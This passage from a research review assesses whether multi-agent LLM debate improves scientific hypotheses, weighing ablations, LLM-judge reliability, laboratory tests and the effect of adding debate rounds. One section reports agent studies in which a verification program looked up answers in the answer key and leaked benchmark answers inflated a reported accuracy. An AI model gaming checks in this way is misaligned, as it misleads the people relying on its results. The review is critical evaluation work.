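Oh and colleagues tested personas with and without debate, so the effects of each can be separated. Debate added 5.77 points without personas and 4.27 with them. Personas added 2.10 points to a single response but only 0.60 to a debate. The literature alone made single responses worse, perhaps because the model summarised the abstracts instead of proposing a hypothesis. Part of the 5.77-point gain therefore makes up for a problem that a better prompt could also fix. Debate without personas still scored 3.67 points higher than the best single response, which scored 9.00.

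This is still a wide margin, but the scoring rules favour debate. A quarter of the points are for "cross-perspective integration", the criterion on which debate had its largest advantage. A response that reflects only one perspective gets zero for this, so a lone agent could propose an excellent material and still lose five points. The problems also suit a debate between a materials expert and a manufacturing expert, since many require a design that performs well without being too hard to produce.

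One problem was to design a sodium-ion battery anode that could swell and shrink without breaking and be mass-produced. The single response recommended particles with a loose core inside a carbon shell. This design would protect each particle, but the response developed the manufacturing less fully. The debaters settled on porous microspheres made by spray drying, a process that works at industrial scale. The withheld paper, from 2017, had also used spray drying to make microspheres with small internal voids. The debate therefore came closer to a design that works, although Gemini may have been trained on the 2017 paper. Oh and colleagues restricted the literature the system could search, but they could not remove what the model had already learned in training.

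They also used the system to find out why a synthesis in their own laboratory kept failing. The agents' debate suggested the washing step was the problem, and after the researchers washed the material more gently, microscope images showed more uniform particles. They did not compare this advice with a single agent's, so although the debate was useful, it may not have been necessary.

The debate used far more resources than a single response, since two debaters each spoke in three rounds and a moderator added a seventh response. The experiment also didn't test a single agent revising its own answer. The debaters worked from hundreds of abstracts, divided into one set each, while the single agent received both sets merged. Some of the debate's gain could therefore come from each debater reading less material at a time.

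*Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger comparison, in which the lone agent improved its proposal through repeated self-reflection. In the group set-ups, three agents discussed an AI research topic for four rounds, then one wrote the proposal. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and each set-up produced 1,000 proposals across 20 topics. Qwen3-32B and o1-mini judged the proposals. The groups' proposals clearly beat the lone agent's, especially when one agent led the group.

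However, when Chen and colleagues gave the agents different levels of seniority, teams without senior members failed to beat a single competent agent. Every agent was the same model, so the instructions must have made the difference. Telling three agents that they are beginners seems to cancel the benefit of using a group.

This study has some of the same weaknesses as the battery experiment. One of its criteria, "integration depth", measures how well a proposal combines different perspectives, which again favours a group. If the lone agent worked for the same five rounds, it wrote five responses while the group wrote thirteen. Human reviewers scored 100 of the lone agent's proposals to check the LLM judges, but none of the group's, so their ratings can't show whether people would prefer the debated versions.

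### When extra critics add nothing

Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, used a self-revision baseline in which GPT-4o-mini proposed ideas, criticised them and revised them once. They compared this with two to four critics working in parallel, with two to four rounds of criticism and revision by the same model, and with agents that had expertise in another field, such as physics or psychology. They generated 7,000 ideas in total on seven AI topics.

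GPT-4 then ranked the resulting proposals in a tournament. For each comparison with the baseline, Ueda and colleagues calculated the share of the top 10, 20 and 40 places that went to the alternative method. A share of 50% means the two methods did equally well.

| Method | Share of top 10 | Share of top 20 | Share of top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parallel critics | 41% | 47% | 50% |
| Three rounds of self-revision | 52% | 47% | 50% |
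| Critic from another field | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Proposer from another field | 45% | 50% | 49% |

Adding critics never improved on the baseline, even though it used more computation. With four critics, the model writes six responses per set of ideas, compared with three in the baseline. This difference strengthens the negative result, though it would usually make a positive result for debate less convincing.

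The specialist critic was the only change that came out ahead at all three cut-offs. Proposals made with it took 55% of the top ten places across seven topics, or about 38 of 70, where an even split would be 35. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make proposals more feasible, but their tournament recorded only which proposal GPT-4 preferred overall. They also did not compare the quality of self-revised ideas with that of ideas that received no criticism, so one round of self-criticism may already have supplied most of the benefit.

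GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a critic built on a stronger model might find more to object to. Still, this result is consistent with Sci-Mind, where a critic with the same goal as the proposer added little to self-revision. Both experiments suggest that a critic needs something the proposer lacks in order to help.

### Comparing whole systems

VirSci extends this idea by building its agents from the anonymized publication records of real scientists. The agents form a team, agree on a topic, propose ideas, vote for the most novel one and write an abstract. *Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared VirSci with the AI Scientist, a single-agent system, and with HypoGen, another multi-agent system.

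They used LLM reviews, human ratings and measurements of the text. For the measurements, a program converts each abstract into a list of numbers so that abstracts on similar subjects are close together. It then compares the new abstract with papers from before and after a chosen date. The overall novelty score, ON, is:

ON = (HD × CI) / CD

HD is the average distance from the five most similar earlier papers, and CD is the average distance from the five most similar later ones. CI is the average number of citations those later papers received. An idea scores well if it differs from past work but resembles later work that researchers cited often. The score correlated at 0.52 with human novelty ratings of 200 abstracts, so it captures some of what people mean by novelty but misses a lot.

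VirSci beat the AI Scientist and HypoGen on every measure in the comparison. When the systems ran on GPT-4o, human raters gave VirSci 5.24 for novelty and 4.52 for feasibility, against 4.94 and 4.18 for the AI Scientist. On average over three models, VirSci's abstracts were 13.8% closer to later research than the AI Scientist's, and the later papers they resembled had 44.1% more citations. The citation gain was 17% with GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, and more than 50% with each of the two Llama models. HypoGen also has several agents, but it scored below the AI Scientist for novelty with GPT-4o.

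These comparisons can't isolate the effect of discussion, because VirSci also differs from the AI Scientist in how it chooses topics, finds papers and selects ideas. Su and colleagues adjusted the systems' settings to make them more comparable. They measured their own teams' computation as the number of members times the number of turns. This measure omits the extra text that members of larger teams read, so a team of eight can use more than twice as many tokens as a team of four over the same number of turns.

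Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, also compared whole systems, but without asking a judge which ideas were better. They generated 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, each starting from five published papers. Their methods included a single response, a discussion among agents (Agent Laboratory), and a tournament system (Co-Scientist). They measured how far each idea moved from its five papers, and how many of the following year's most common research keywords the ideas covered.

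| Method | Distance from the starting papers | Share of next year's keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 28.2% |

The multi-agent systems moved further from their starting point, but their ideas covered fewer of the subjects that scientists went on to study. The ideas weren't necessarily worse, since a good idea may concern a subject that few people are working on. But an LLM judge that rewards novelty would probably count the extra distance as an improvement even if it wasn't one. Unlike the single-response method, the multi-agent systems could also search for additional papers, so discussion may not have caused either difference.

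### The missing test at equal cost

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that debate can improve on one agent's first attempt, at least when an LLM judges the results. They also suggest that the agents need different goals or knowledge. They do not show that debate is the best use of the extra computation, because none of them fully matched token use across methods.

| Study | Single-agent comparison | Work done by the debaters | Source of the scores |
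|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Same system without debate | Two extra panels | Apparently the system's own quality check |
| Jia and colleagues | No debate, and self-revision | Up to six rounds | Automated evaluators |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Self-revision in one response | 21 model calls | LLM judge |
| Oh and colleagues | One response | 7 responses | LLM judge, same model as the debaters |
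| Chen and colleagues | Repeated self-reflection | 13 responses | Two LLM judges |
| Ueda and colleagues | One self-critique and revision | Up to 6 responses with parallel critics | LLM judge |
| Su and colleagues | The AI Scientist | Team size times number of turns | LLM judge, human raters and text measures |
| Tang and Yang | One response | Different for each system | Text and keyword measures |

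More computation does not always produce better proposals. *Distill, Debate, Discover* compared InsightAgents with three other systems on 100 topics. ResearchAgent, which revises proposals after feedback from reviewing agents, cost slightly more than InsightAgents but lost to it in almost 90% of comparisons. The idea-generation stage of AI Scientist-v2, a newer version of the AI Scientist, cost 0.32 cents per idea, compared with 10.4 cents for a full InsightAgents run, but won about 30–40% of comparisons, depending on the judge. It also won most of the comparisons on feasibility. It could have produced 32 ideas for the price of one InsightAgents proposal, but the experiment used only one.

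How much those extra ideas would help depends on how different they are and how well the system can choose among them. Suppose that the quality of independent proposals on a topic follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a selector's ratings have a correlation of ρ with true quality. Choosing the highest-rated of k proposals then improves quality, on average, by:

gain = ρ × σ × mₖ

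Here mₖ is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three proposals and 1.49 for nine. A perfect selector would therefore gain about one and a half standard deviations from nine proposals. With a correlation of 0.35, the highest that Bao and colleagues found between LLM judges from 2025 and scientists, the gain would be only about half a standard deviation.

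The formula also shows that such a test would be biased if the same LLM judge both selected the best of nine proposals and scored the final results. The judge's selection ratings and final scores would agree almost perfectly, making sampling look much better than it is. The final scores should come from a different judge, preferably a human.

Debate could still beat independent sampling. In the experiment by Ueda and colleagues, 31% of ideas from a single pass without criticism were near-duplicates of other ideas. If an agent keeps proposing similar hypotheses, σ is small and choosing among them helps little. A critic could then be more useful than another sample, because it can point out a flaw that all the proposals share.

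The missing comparison is between debate, self-revision in separate steps, and independent sampling with a selector, all using the same number of tokens. It would be inexpensive to run. The debate stage of InsightAgents costs 6.2 cents per topic, or about $6 for 100 topics, and the other two methods would each have the same budget.

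## Do the gains hold up with human judges and real experiments?

Most of the evidence that debate improves hypotheses comes from LLM judges. Human judges and laboratory experiments have tested only parts of this claim, and one careful comparison by human readers was unfavorable to debate. Three claims need separate evidence: that debate finds faults, that it improves ideas, and that it picks ideas that work when tried. A critic can find a real fault that nobody can repair, and a well-repaired proposal can still fail in the laboratory.

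### Authors preferred a single pass

Havranek and Irsova (2026) tested whether debate makes AI criticism more useful to the people who receive it in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* They built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to beat a single pass by a frontier model. For each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies), the researchers who wrote it ranked three AI reports on their paper, one from each method, by how useful they were for improving it. They did not know which method had produced which report. All the reports followed a common length and template, so a debate could not win by producing a longer document. Havranek and Irsova registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

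On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

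This experiment tested feedback on finished papers, not new hypotheses. By the time researchers finish a meta-analysis, they have chosen the question and collected the data, so an objection to the basic idea isn't of much use, though it could save months if it came before the work began. The rankings also measured how useful the reports seemed, and an author may prefer a list of easy corrections to a serious criticism. Still, the tools had to find faults in research and explain them, as a critic does in a debate over a hypothesis.

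In earlier work on feedback, *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) had several LLM instances discuss a paper before writing comments on it. D'Arcy concluded in *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents* that such discussion can substantially improve the quality and specificity of the output. However, MARG's models could not process a long paper at once, so the system divided the text among its agents. Some of its advantage may have come from covering the whole paper, which a current model can do alone.

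Havranek and Irsova also compared the authors' opinions with those of AI judges. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last. Among the three AI reports, Gemini would have put paper-workshop first, so an experiment judged by Gemini instead of the authors would have favoured that debate tool over the single pass. No Gemini model wrote any of the reports, so a judge's preference for its own family's writing cannot explain the reversal. Choosing a judge from a different model family is therefore not enough to make the scores trustworthy.

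### Finding faults with and without the code

The Agent alphaXiv study tests more directly whether agents' criticisms are correct. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted it on 19 November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Most experiments involved small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

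One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, with agents as editors and referees. When the referees read only the text of 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were flawed, the objection would therefore raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 11/(11 + 10), or about 52%.

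Agents did much better when they could look at the code. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor posted a warning, another agent discovered that benchmark answers had leaked into its own experiment and withdrew the paper from the journal. The paper had reported 91.7% accuracy, but without the leaked answers accuracy was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

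A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees were therefore fairly good at telling serious objections from minor ones, but about half of their major objections did not overturn the main conclusion, and it took running the scripts to find out which.

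Agents that debate a hypothesis before implementation have no results to check and usually no code, so they are in much the same position as the text-only referees. They can still test some objections against existing data, such as the one about the missing spatial grid in Sci-Mind. Testing a prediction that an effect will be too small to detect might require a quick simulation. Without such a check, a second agent's agreement adds little, particularly if both agents run on the same model. About two-thirds of the agents in the Agent alphaXiv study ran on Claude models, and they shared blind spots. Torres describes a similar problem in a protein-design competition, where a separate reviewer agent helped one team but could not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions.

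Two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, they scored the agents' papers 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour but 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. The small novelty gap deserves little weight because all 21 text-only judge set-ups in the same study failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled.

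A comparison in one field, continual learning (training a model on new tasks without erasing old ones), showed a much larger gap. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Some of this gap comes from selection, because all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences. Neither comparison included agents working alone, so the study does not show whether discussion made the agents' ideas more or less original.

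### How well LLM judges predict expert opinion

To find out whether debate improves an idea, researchers need a way to measure the idea's quality. The largest test of automated measures is a survey by Bao and colleagues, who invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The 6,749 who took part each received five AI-generated hypotheses to rate, and 5,259 of them provided usable ratings.

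Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with these experts, with correlations of at most 0.35. Asking the evaluators to use the extremes of the scale barely spread out their scores. They did slightly better at direct comparisons, matching the scientist's preference between two hypotheses 53–61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The evaluators' preferences also shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic.

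The LLM judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than those in the scientists' own papers. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no expert evidence in their survey to support this preference. The preference may be partly right, since human reviewers in earlier studies also found AI ideas more novel. The size of the apparent advantage depends heavily on the judge, however, as Gemini's gap was about twice as large as DeepSeek's for the same task.

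Some of the disagreement is noise in the experts' own ratings. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used 228 expert ratings of 98 research ideas, half of them human and half AI-generated. When a program repeatedly divided each idea's ratings into two random groups, the groups' average novelty scores correlated at only 0.262. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well two full panels would agree from the correlation between half-panels, r:

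2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.262 / 1.262 ≈ 0.415

If the raters' errors are independent, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with a noisy panel is at most the square root of the panel's reliability, or √0.415 ≈ 0.64. A correlation of 0.35 is a little over half of that maximum. This comparison is rough because the interval around 0.415 runs from 0.113 to 0.605, and the scientists in the larger survey may have been more consistent.

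Noise among experts cannot be the whole explanation. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. In biology, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. Expert taste is therefore partly predictable, and the standard judges missed patterns they could have learned. Specialised metrics have not solved the problem either. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a novelty metric that correlated at 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 0.385.

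Newer LLM judges may be much better. In a test of InsightPro, Liu and colleagues asked three experts to score 72 ideas from six systems on six criteria. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The ideas also kept their original formats, so a shared dislike of one system's presentation could raise the correlation even if the experts and the judge disagreed about the ideas. On soundness, which a critic is mainly supposed to improve, the experts agreed with one another less than on any other criterion, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them even less.

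### What a weak judge does to an ablation

An ablation scored by an unreliable judge can mislead in two opposite directions. Suppose the judge's score, J, depends on a proposal's real quality, Q, and on features that the judge likes but that do not make the idea better, S. These might include careful-sounding caveats or references to many perspectives. If Q and S are independent and each is measured in standard deviations, the effect of adding debate is:

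ΔJ = ρΔQ + βΔS

ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and real quality, and β is the strength of the judge's preference for the other features. With ρ at 0.35, a debate that improves quality by one standard deviation raises the score by only 0.35 standard deviations. A noisy but unbiased judge therefore understates real improvements, and it would not keep showing large gains from debate if there were none.

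A biased judge can raise scores even when the ideas have not improved. If β is 0.5 and debate raises S by one standard deviation without changing quality, the score rises by 0.5. Quality alone would have to improve by 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4 standard deviations, to produce the same rise. The score does not distinguish between these cases, and repeating the experiment on more topics would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

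In the ablation of InsightAgents, debated proposals received about 81% of the novelty score in direct comparisons with single-agent proposals. If a judge picked the more novel proposal 61% of the time and made its errors at random, debated proposals could not score above 61% on average, even if every one of them were more novel. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged that experiment, may be more accurate than the judges in the survey, or the differences may have been easier to see. The scores may also reflect something about debated proposals that has little to do with novelty. Only expert ratings of both versions could separate these explanations.

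The ablations of AutoResearchClaw and Sci-Mind have the same weakness because they also relied on automated scores. They show that debate changes the output in ways that raise those scores. Comparing two kinds of debate is somewhat more reliable than comparing debate with no debate, because both versions have been through criticism and probably differ less in style. Sci-Mind's evidence that critics should have different goals from proposers is therefore more convincing than the exact size of its gain over a single agent.

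### Which co-scientist hypotheses worked in the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, which ranks hypotheses in a tournament, has been through more outside tests than most debate systems. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tournament ratings rose steadily as the system worked on 203 research goals. Human rankings were less decisive. For 11 biomedical goals, the experts who had set them ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three single models of the time. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but randomly ordering the four outputs would give an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, chance alone would typically move that average by about 0.34.

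The laboratory tests concerned leukaemia, liver scarring and the spread of genes between bacteria. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the system suggested existing drugs and drug combinations, which experts reviewed before testing. Several of these treatments selectively killed cancer cells in the laboratory at concentrations realistic for patients.

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, reported both failures and successes. They asked the co-scientist how epigenomic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein, and one of the scientists chose two other targets from the literature for comparison. The team tested drugs against all five in organoids, which are small lab-grown clusters of human liver tissue.

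| Target | Chosen by | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-scientist | Less scarring |
| BRD4 | Co-scientist | Less scarring with all three drugs |
| DNMT1 | Co-scientist | No reduction, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Scientist | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Scientist | No reduction |

The HDAC drug, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment, which could make further testing easier. Two useful targets out of three is a good result for the co-scientist, but it does not show that the system chooses better than a scientist. If two of these five targets work and the co-scientist's three were picked from the five at random, they would include both working targets with probability 3/10.

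In the bacterial test, a research group asked the co-scientist how certain packages of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread across species. The group had already discovered the answer but had not yet published it, so the system could not have copied it from a published paper. The co-scientist proposed that the packages use tails from different viruses to enter new hosts, which matched the group's experiments. This was only one question, though, and the researchers, who already knew the answer, had done a large part of the discovery by identifying a question worth asking.

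The failed DNMT1 target contradicts a figure caption in which Gottweis and colleagues write that laboratory experiments verified all the hypotheses, if "verified" means confirmed. None of these tests establishes a treatment for patients. Nature Asia likewise notes that the treatments suggested by Robin, another multi-agent system published in *Nature* on the same day, still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Zitnik (2026) observes more generally in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several AI systems have produced findings confirmed in the laboratory, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

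### Did the debate make the difference?

A successful experiment supports the hypothesis but does not show which part of the system produced it. Debate is only one part of the co-scientist, and scientists took part in all three laboratory projects. Gemini might have suggested HDAC and BRD4 in a single response. The liver experiment does not rule this out because it compared the system's choices only with those of one scientist.

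Gottweis and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. A debate prompt substantially improved the ranking of hypotheses and reduced the judge's tendency to favour an option because of its position. Web search prevented the reviewing agent from accepting ideas that seemed new but were implausible, and repeated rewriting improved the hypotheses. Debate therefore plausibly helps sort ideas, but a better ranking in an ablation does not show how many more of the top hypotheses would succeed in an experiment.

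A direct test would give the same model the same literature and token budget, once with debate and once without it. Scientists would then test the top hypotheses from both versions without knowing which version had produced them. If debated hypotheses succeed with probability p₁ and the others with probability p₂, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about:

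n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

At the usual 5% significance threshold, each group would need about 32 hypotheses if two-thirds of the debated hypotheses worked and one-third of the others did. If half of the others worked, each group would need about 134. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs in total, so even the smaller comparison would be a large laboratory project. As Zitnik points out, checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources in mathematics and program search, so those fields are a better place to test whether debate picks ideas that work.

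## How does quality change as debate rounds are added?

On questions with known answers, most of the improvement from a debate comes in the first exchange. Later rounds usually make little difference, and in some experiments accuracy slowly falls. There is much less evidence about debates over research hypotheses.

Six studies reported scores for different numbers of debate rounds while keeping the models and task the same. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), two teams of agents turned written planning problems into equations and code, then debated any differences in their answers. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a critic and a defender argued over whether a chatbot's response was harmful, and the study compared a judge's ruling with human labels. In *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), two copies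 of GPT-4o used an online shop's product photo and title to work out details such as heel height.

The other three used open models. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked two small models whether the behaviour in a short story would be acceptable in a given country, and a larger model settled any disagreement. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, had two agents debate whether a passage answers a search query. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions and took a vote at the end. Two further papers describe the pattern but don't give exact scores for each round. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) tested debate on maths problems, and *MADA-RL* (2026) trained small models to debate.

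In the table, round 0 is the agents' first answers. Huang and Caragea call those answers round 1, so the table lowers their round numbers by one. Ban and colleagues assign the agents opposite stances at the start instead of letting them answer freely. Those agents' first verdicts also count as round 0, because neither agent has read an argument by the other when it writes them.

| Study and task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Later rounds |
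|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Ling and colleagues: hard planning problems | 54.1 | 79.3 | – | – | – | – | Small changes |
| The same: industrial problems | – | 71.0 | – | 74.0 | – | – | Small rise |
| The same: easy problems | – | – | 93.4 | 92.5 | – | – | Slight fall |
| Lin, Shen and colleagues: harmful responses (κ) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 | Rise, then level |
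| Huang and Caragea: product details | 85.7 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 | – | Level or slight fall |
| Ki and colleagues: etiquette | – | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | Level |
| Ban and colleagues: search relevance | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 | – | – | – | Level |
| Choi and colleagues: seven question sets, Qwen | 76.9 | – | 73.8 | 71.1 | – | 70.5 | Fall |
| The same: Llama | 72.4 | – | 69.3 | 67.9 | – | 67.6 | Fall |
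| *M3MAD-Bench*: maths | – | – | – | – | – | – | Level or slight fall |
| *MADA-RL*: models trained to debate | – | – | – | – | – | – | Smaller and smaller gains |

The scores are percentages, except for the safety rulings, which use Cohen's κ. κ measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Most of the gain comes early

The rise from 54.1% to 79.3% is the largest in the table, but it probably overstates the effect of debate. In a separate test on the same benchmark, Lin, Ling and colleagues found that the two teams scored 79.3% and 78.4% on their own and 81.1% after debating, a gain of only 1.8 points over the better team. The scores suggest that the benchmark has 111 problems, which would make this a gain of two problems. Teams that score 79.3% and 78.4% alone must both be right on at least 79.3 + 78.4 − 100 = 57.7% of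 the problems. Their starting score would therefore be above 54.1% even if only shared correct answers counted, so the two tests must differ in their set-up or scoring.

The curve for the safety rulings is steadier. The first exchange produced about three-quarters of the total rise in κ. Attacks on the chatbots succeeded about 29% of the time on average. At that rate, the first exchange brought roughly 570 more of the 11,100 rulings into agreement with the human labels, the second and third together added about 170, and the fourth and fifth lost about 50. Round 0 is a single judge with no critic or defender, so the first exchange also adds two more readings of the response. A vote among three independent judges might have produced some of the same gain, but the ablation did not test this.

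In several of these experiments, quality levels off partly because the debate stops once the agents agree. Ban and colleagues used their system to label 116,622 query-passage pairs. The agents initially agreed on about 90% of them. One exchange settled two-thirds of the remaining 12,182, which left 4,056 pairs for human annotators. A further exchange could therefore have changed at most 3.5% of the labels.

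The costs in the safety study also suggest that most debates ended early. The first exchange added $1.63 per 10,000 rulings and the fifth added only $0.30, although agents usually have more text to read in late rounds, so probably fewer than one debate in five reached the fifth exchange. When a system stops debates once agents agree, a flat quality curve therefore doesn't show that extra rounds are harmless to agents that keep talking after they agree.

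### Which declines are real?

In Huang and Caragea's test, accuracy fell by 0.6 points (nine or ten of the 1,610 products) between the first exchange and the fourth. That is about the size of the gap that chance would typically produce between two runs, √2 × 0.39 ≈ 0.55 points, where 0.39 is the standard deviation of the scores when they ran the one-exchange debate three times. The gain from the first exchange was about three times as large as the later fall in the original run, and averaged 2.3 points over the three repeats.

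The fall may still be real, because in their count of individual changes, more answers got worse than got better from the second exchange onwards. But the agents changed fewer answers as the debate went on, from 70 in the first exchange to 20 in the last. If 20 answers change and each is equally likely to get better or worse, the number that get better and the number that get worse will typically differ by four or five.

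Choosing the best round after seeing the scores can make quality seem to peak when it doesn't, just as keeping the best of three papers inflated AutoResearchClaw's average. Huang and Caragea's headline score for debate, 87.9%, matches the score from picking the best round separately for each type of product. After all four exchanges, the debaters scored 86.8%. A vote over ten independent answers, which takes the same number of model calls, scored 86.7%.

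The averages also combine large gains with large losses. On questions about a product's size, GPT-4o's score rose from about 27% to 54% after four rounds of debating with itself. The score of Phi-3.5, a much weaker model, fell from about 38% to 14% on the same questions. About 300 of Phi-3.5's 1,610 answers were still changing after four rounds.

In Ki and colleagues' study, the final scores for etiquette stayed within 1.2 points of one another across rounds. With about 2,600 stories, each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The larger model that settled disagreements scored 79.2% when it answered alone, almost exactly the debate's score in every round. The flat scores may therefore reflect that model more than the debate.

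The debaters' individual accuracies diverged. Gemma's rose from 76.7% after one exchange to 78.1% after five, while Llama's fell from 66.5% to 61.4% after the second exchange and never fully recovered. When Llama worked alone, its accuracy rose steadily, from 65.7% after one pass of self-revision to 67.8% after two and 68.9% after three. Something about reading the other agent's responses, or about the longer prompt that came with them, made extra rounds hurt Llama rather than help it.

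Ban and colleagues made agents continue debating for four more exchanges in 651 cases where their first verdicts matched. The share of agreements that were wrong fell from 5.0% to 3.9% after the first exchange, then was 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.1% after the next three. About 96% of the original agreements survived to the end. The researchers conclude that long debates risk amplifying false consensus. The results support a weaker claim, because the share of wrong agreements only returned to about its starting level, and the dip amounted to about eight cases.

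The best evidence of a real decline comes from Choi and colleagues. They tested two models with three ways of sharing answers, and in five of those six set-ups the average score was lower after five rounds than after two. The size of the drop depends heavily on the task. Qwen's score on simple arithmetic fell from 99% with a vote and no debate to 67% after three rounds. Its average over the other six question sets barely changed after two rounds and then fell slightly: 73.2% with a vote alone, 73.4% after two rounds, 71.8% after three and 71.1% after five.

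Other studies found mixed, mostly small effects. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on general-knowledge puzzles. *Reading the Room* (2026) found no significant change with more rounds, and *RedDebate* (2025) found modest reductions in unsafe responses over five rounds. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. Its agents speak in turn, so all but the first can read earlier responses in the opening round, and its rounds are not exactly equivalent to those in debates that open with independent answers. It also used only 50 science questions, so each question accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

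*WISE* (2025) is the clearest exception. On visual maths puzzles, every form of debate it tested became more accurate with each round. One of its measures counts a puzzle as solved if the right answer appeared in any round so far, so that measure could not fall. But the accuracy of the system's final answer also rose with each added round. Agents may gain more from a long debate when each has noticed different things in a picture.

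Earlier results were just as mixed. Tillmann's review describes one study in which accuracy peaked at about four rounds, another in which it levelled off there, and a third with a slow decline followed by a sudden improvement between rounds nine and ten. A jump that late probably reflects noise in the experiments more than an effect of debate. Many of the studies stopped after three or four rounds, so they could not have found a later decline.

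Some researchers conclude that a system should add agents instead of rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench*, going from two agents to six raised maths accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6%. This gain could also be chance, because the scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 questions and a standard error of 2.2 points. But Huang and Caragea found that, with one exchange, scores fell from 87.4% for two agents to 86.2% for five.

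### When the discussion leaves the question

Some of the decline may come from problem drift, in which a discussion gradually moves away from its original question. As a debate gets longer, earlier objections fill more of the prompt, so the original question makes up a smaller share of what the agents read.

Ki and colleagues found an extreme form of this. They attributed Llama's lower accuracy in long debates mainly to loops, in which the model failed to move the discussion forward after several turns. Ban and colleagues saw a subtler form when they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The agents wrote longer arguments, which drifted towards calling passages irrelevant, and accuracy on the cases they settled fell from 95.2% to 93.1% or lower.

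To keep small models on topic, Lin, Shen and colleagues choose five safety issues before each debate and give the same list to the critic and the defender. Removing the list lowered κ only from 0.733 to 0.724, so either the agents drifted little in three rounds or the list did little to prevent drift.

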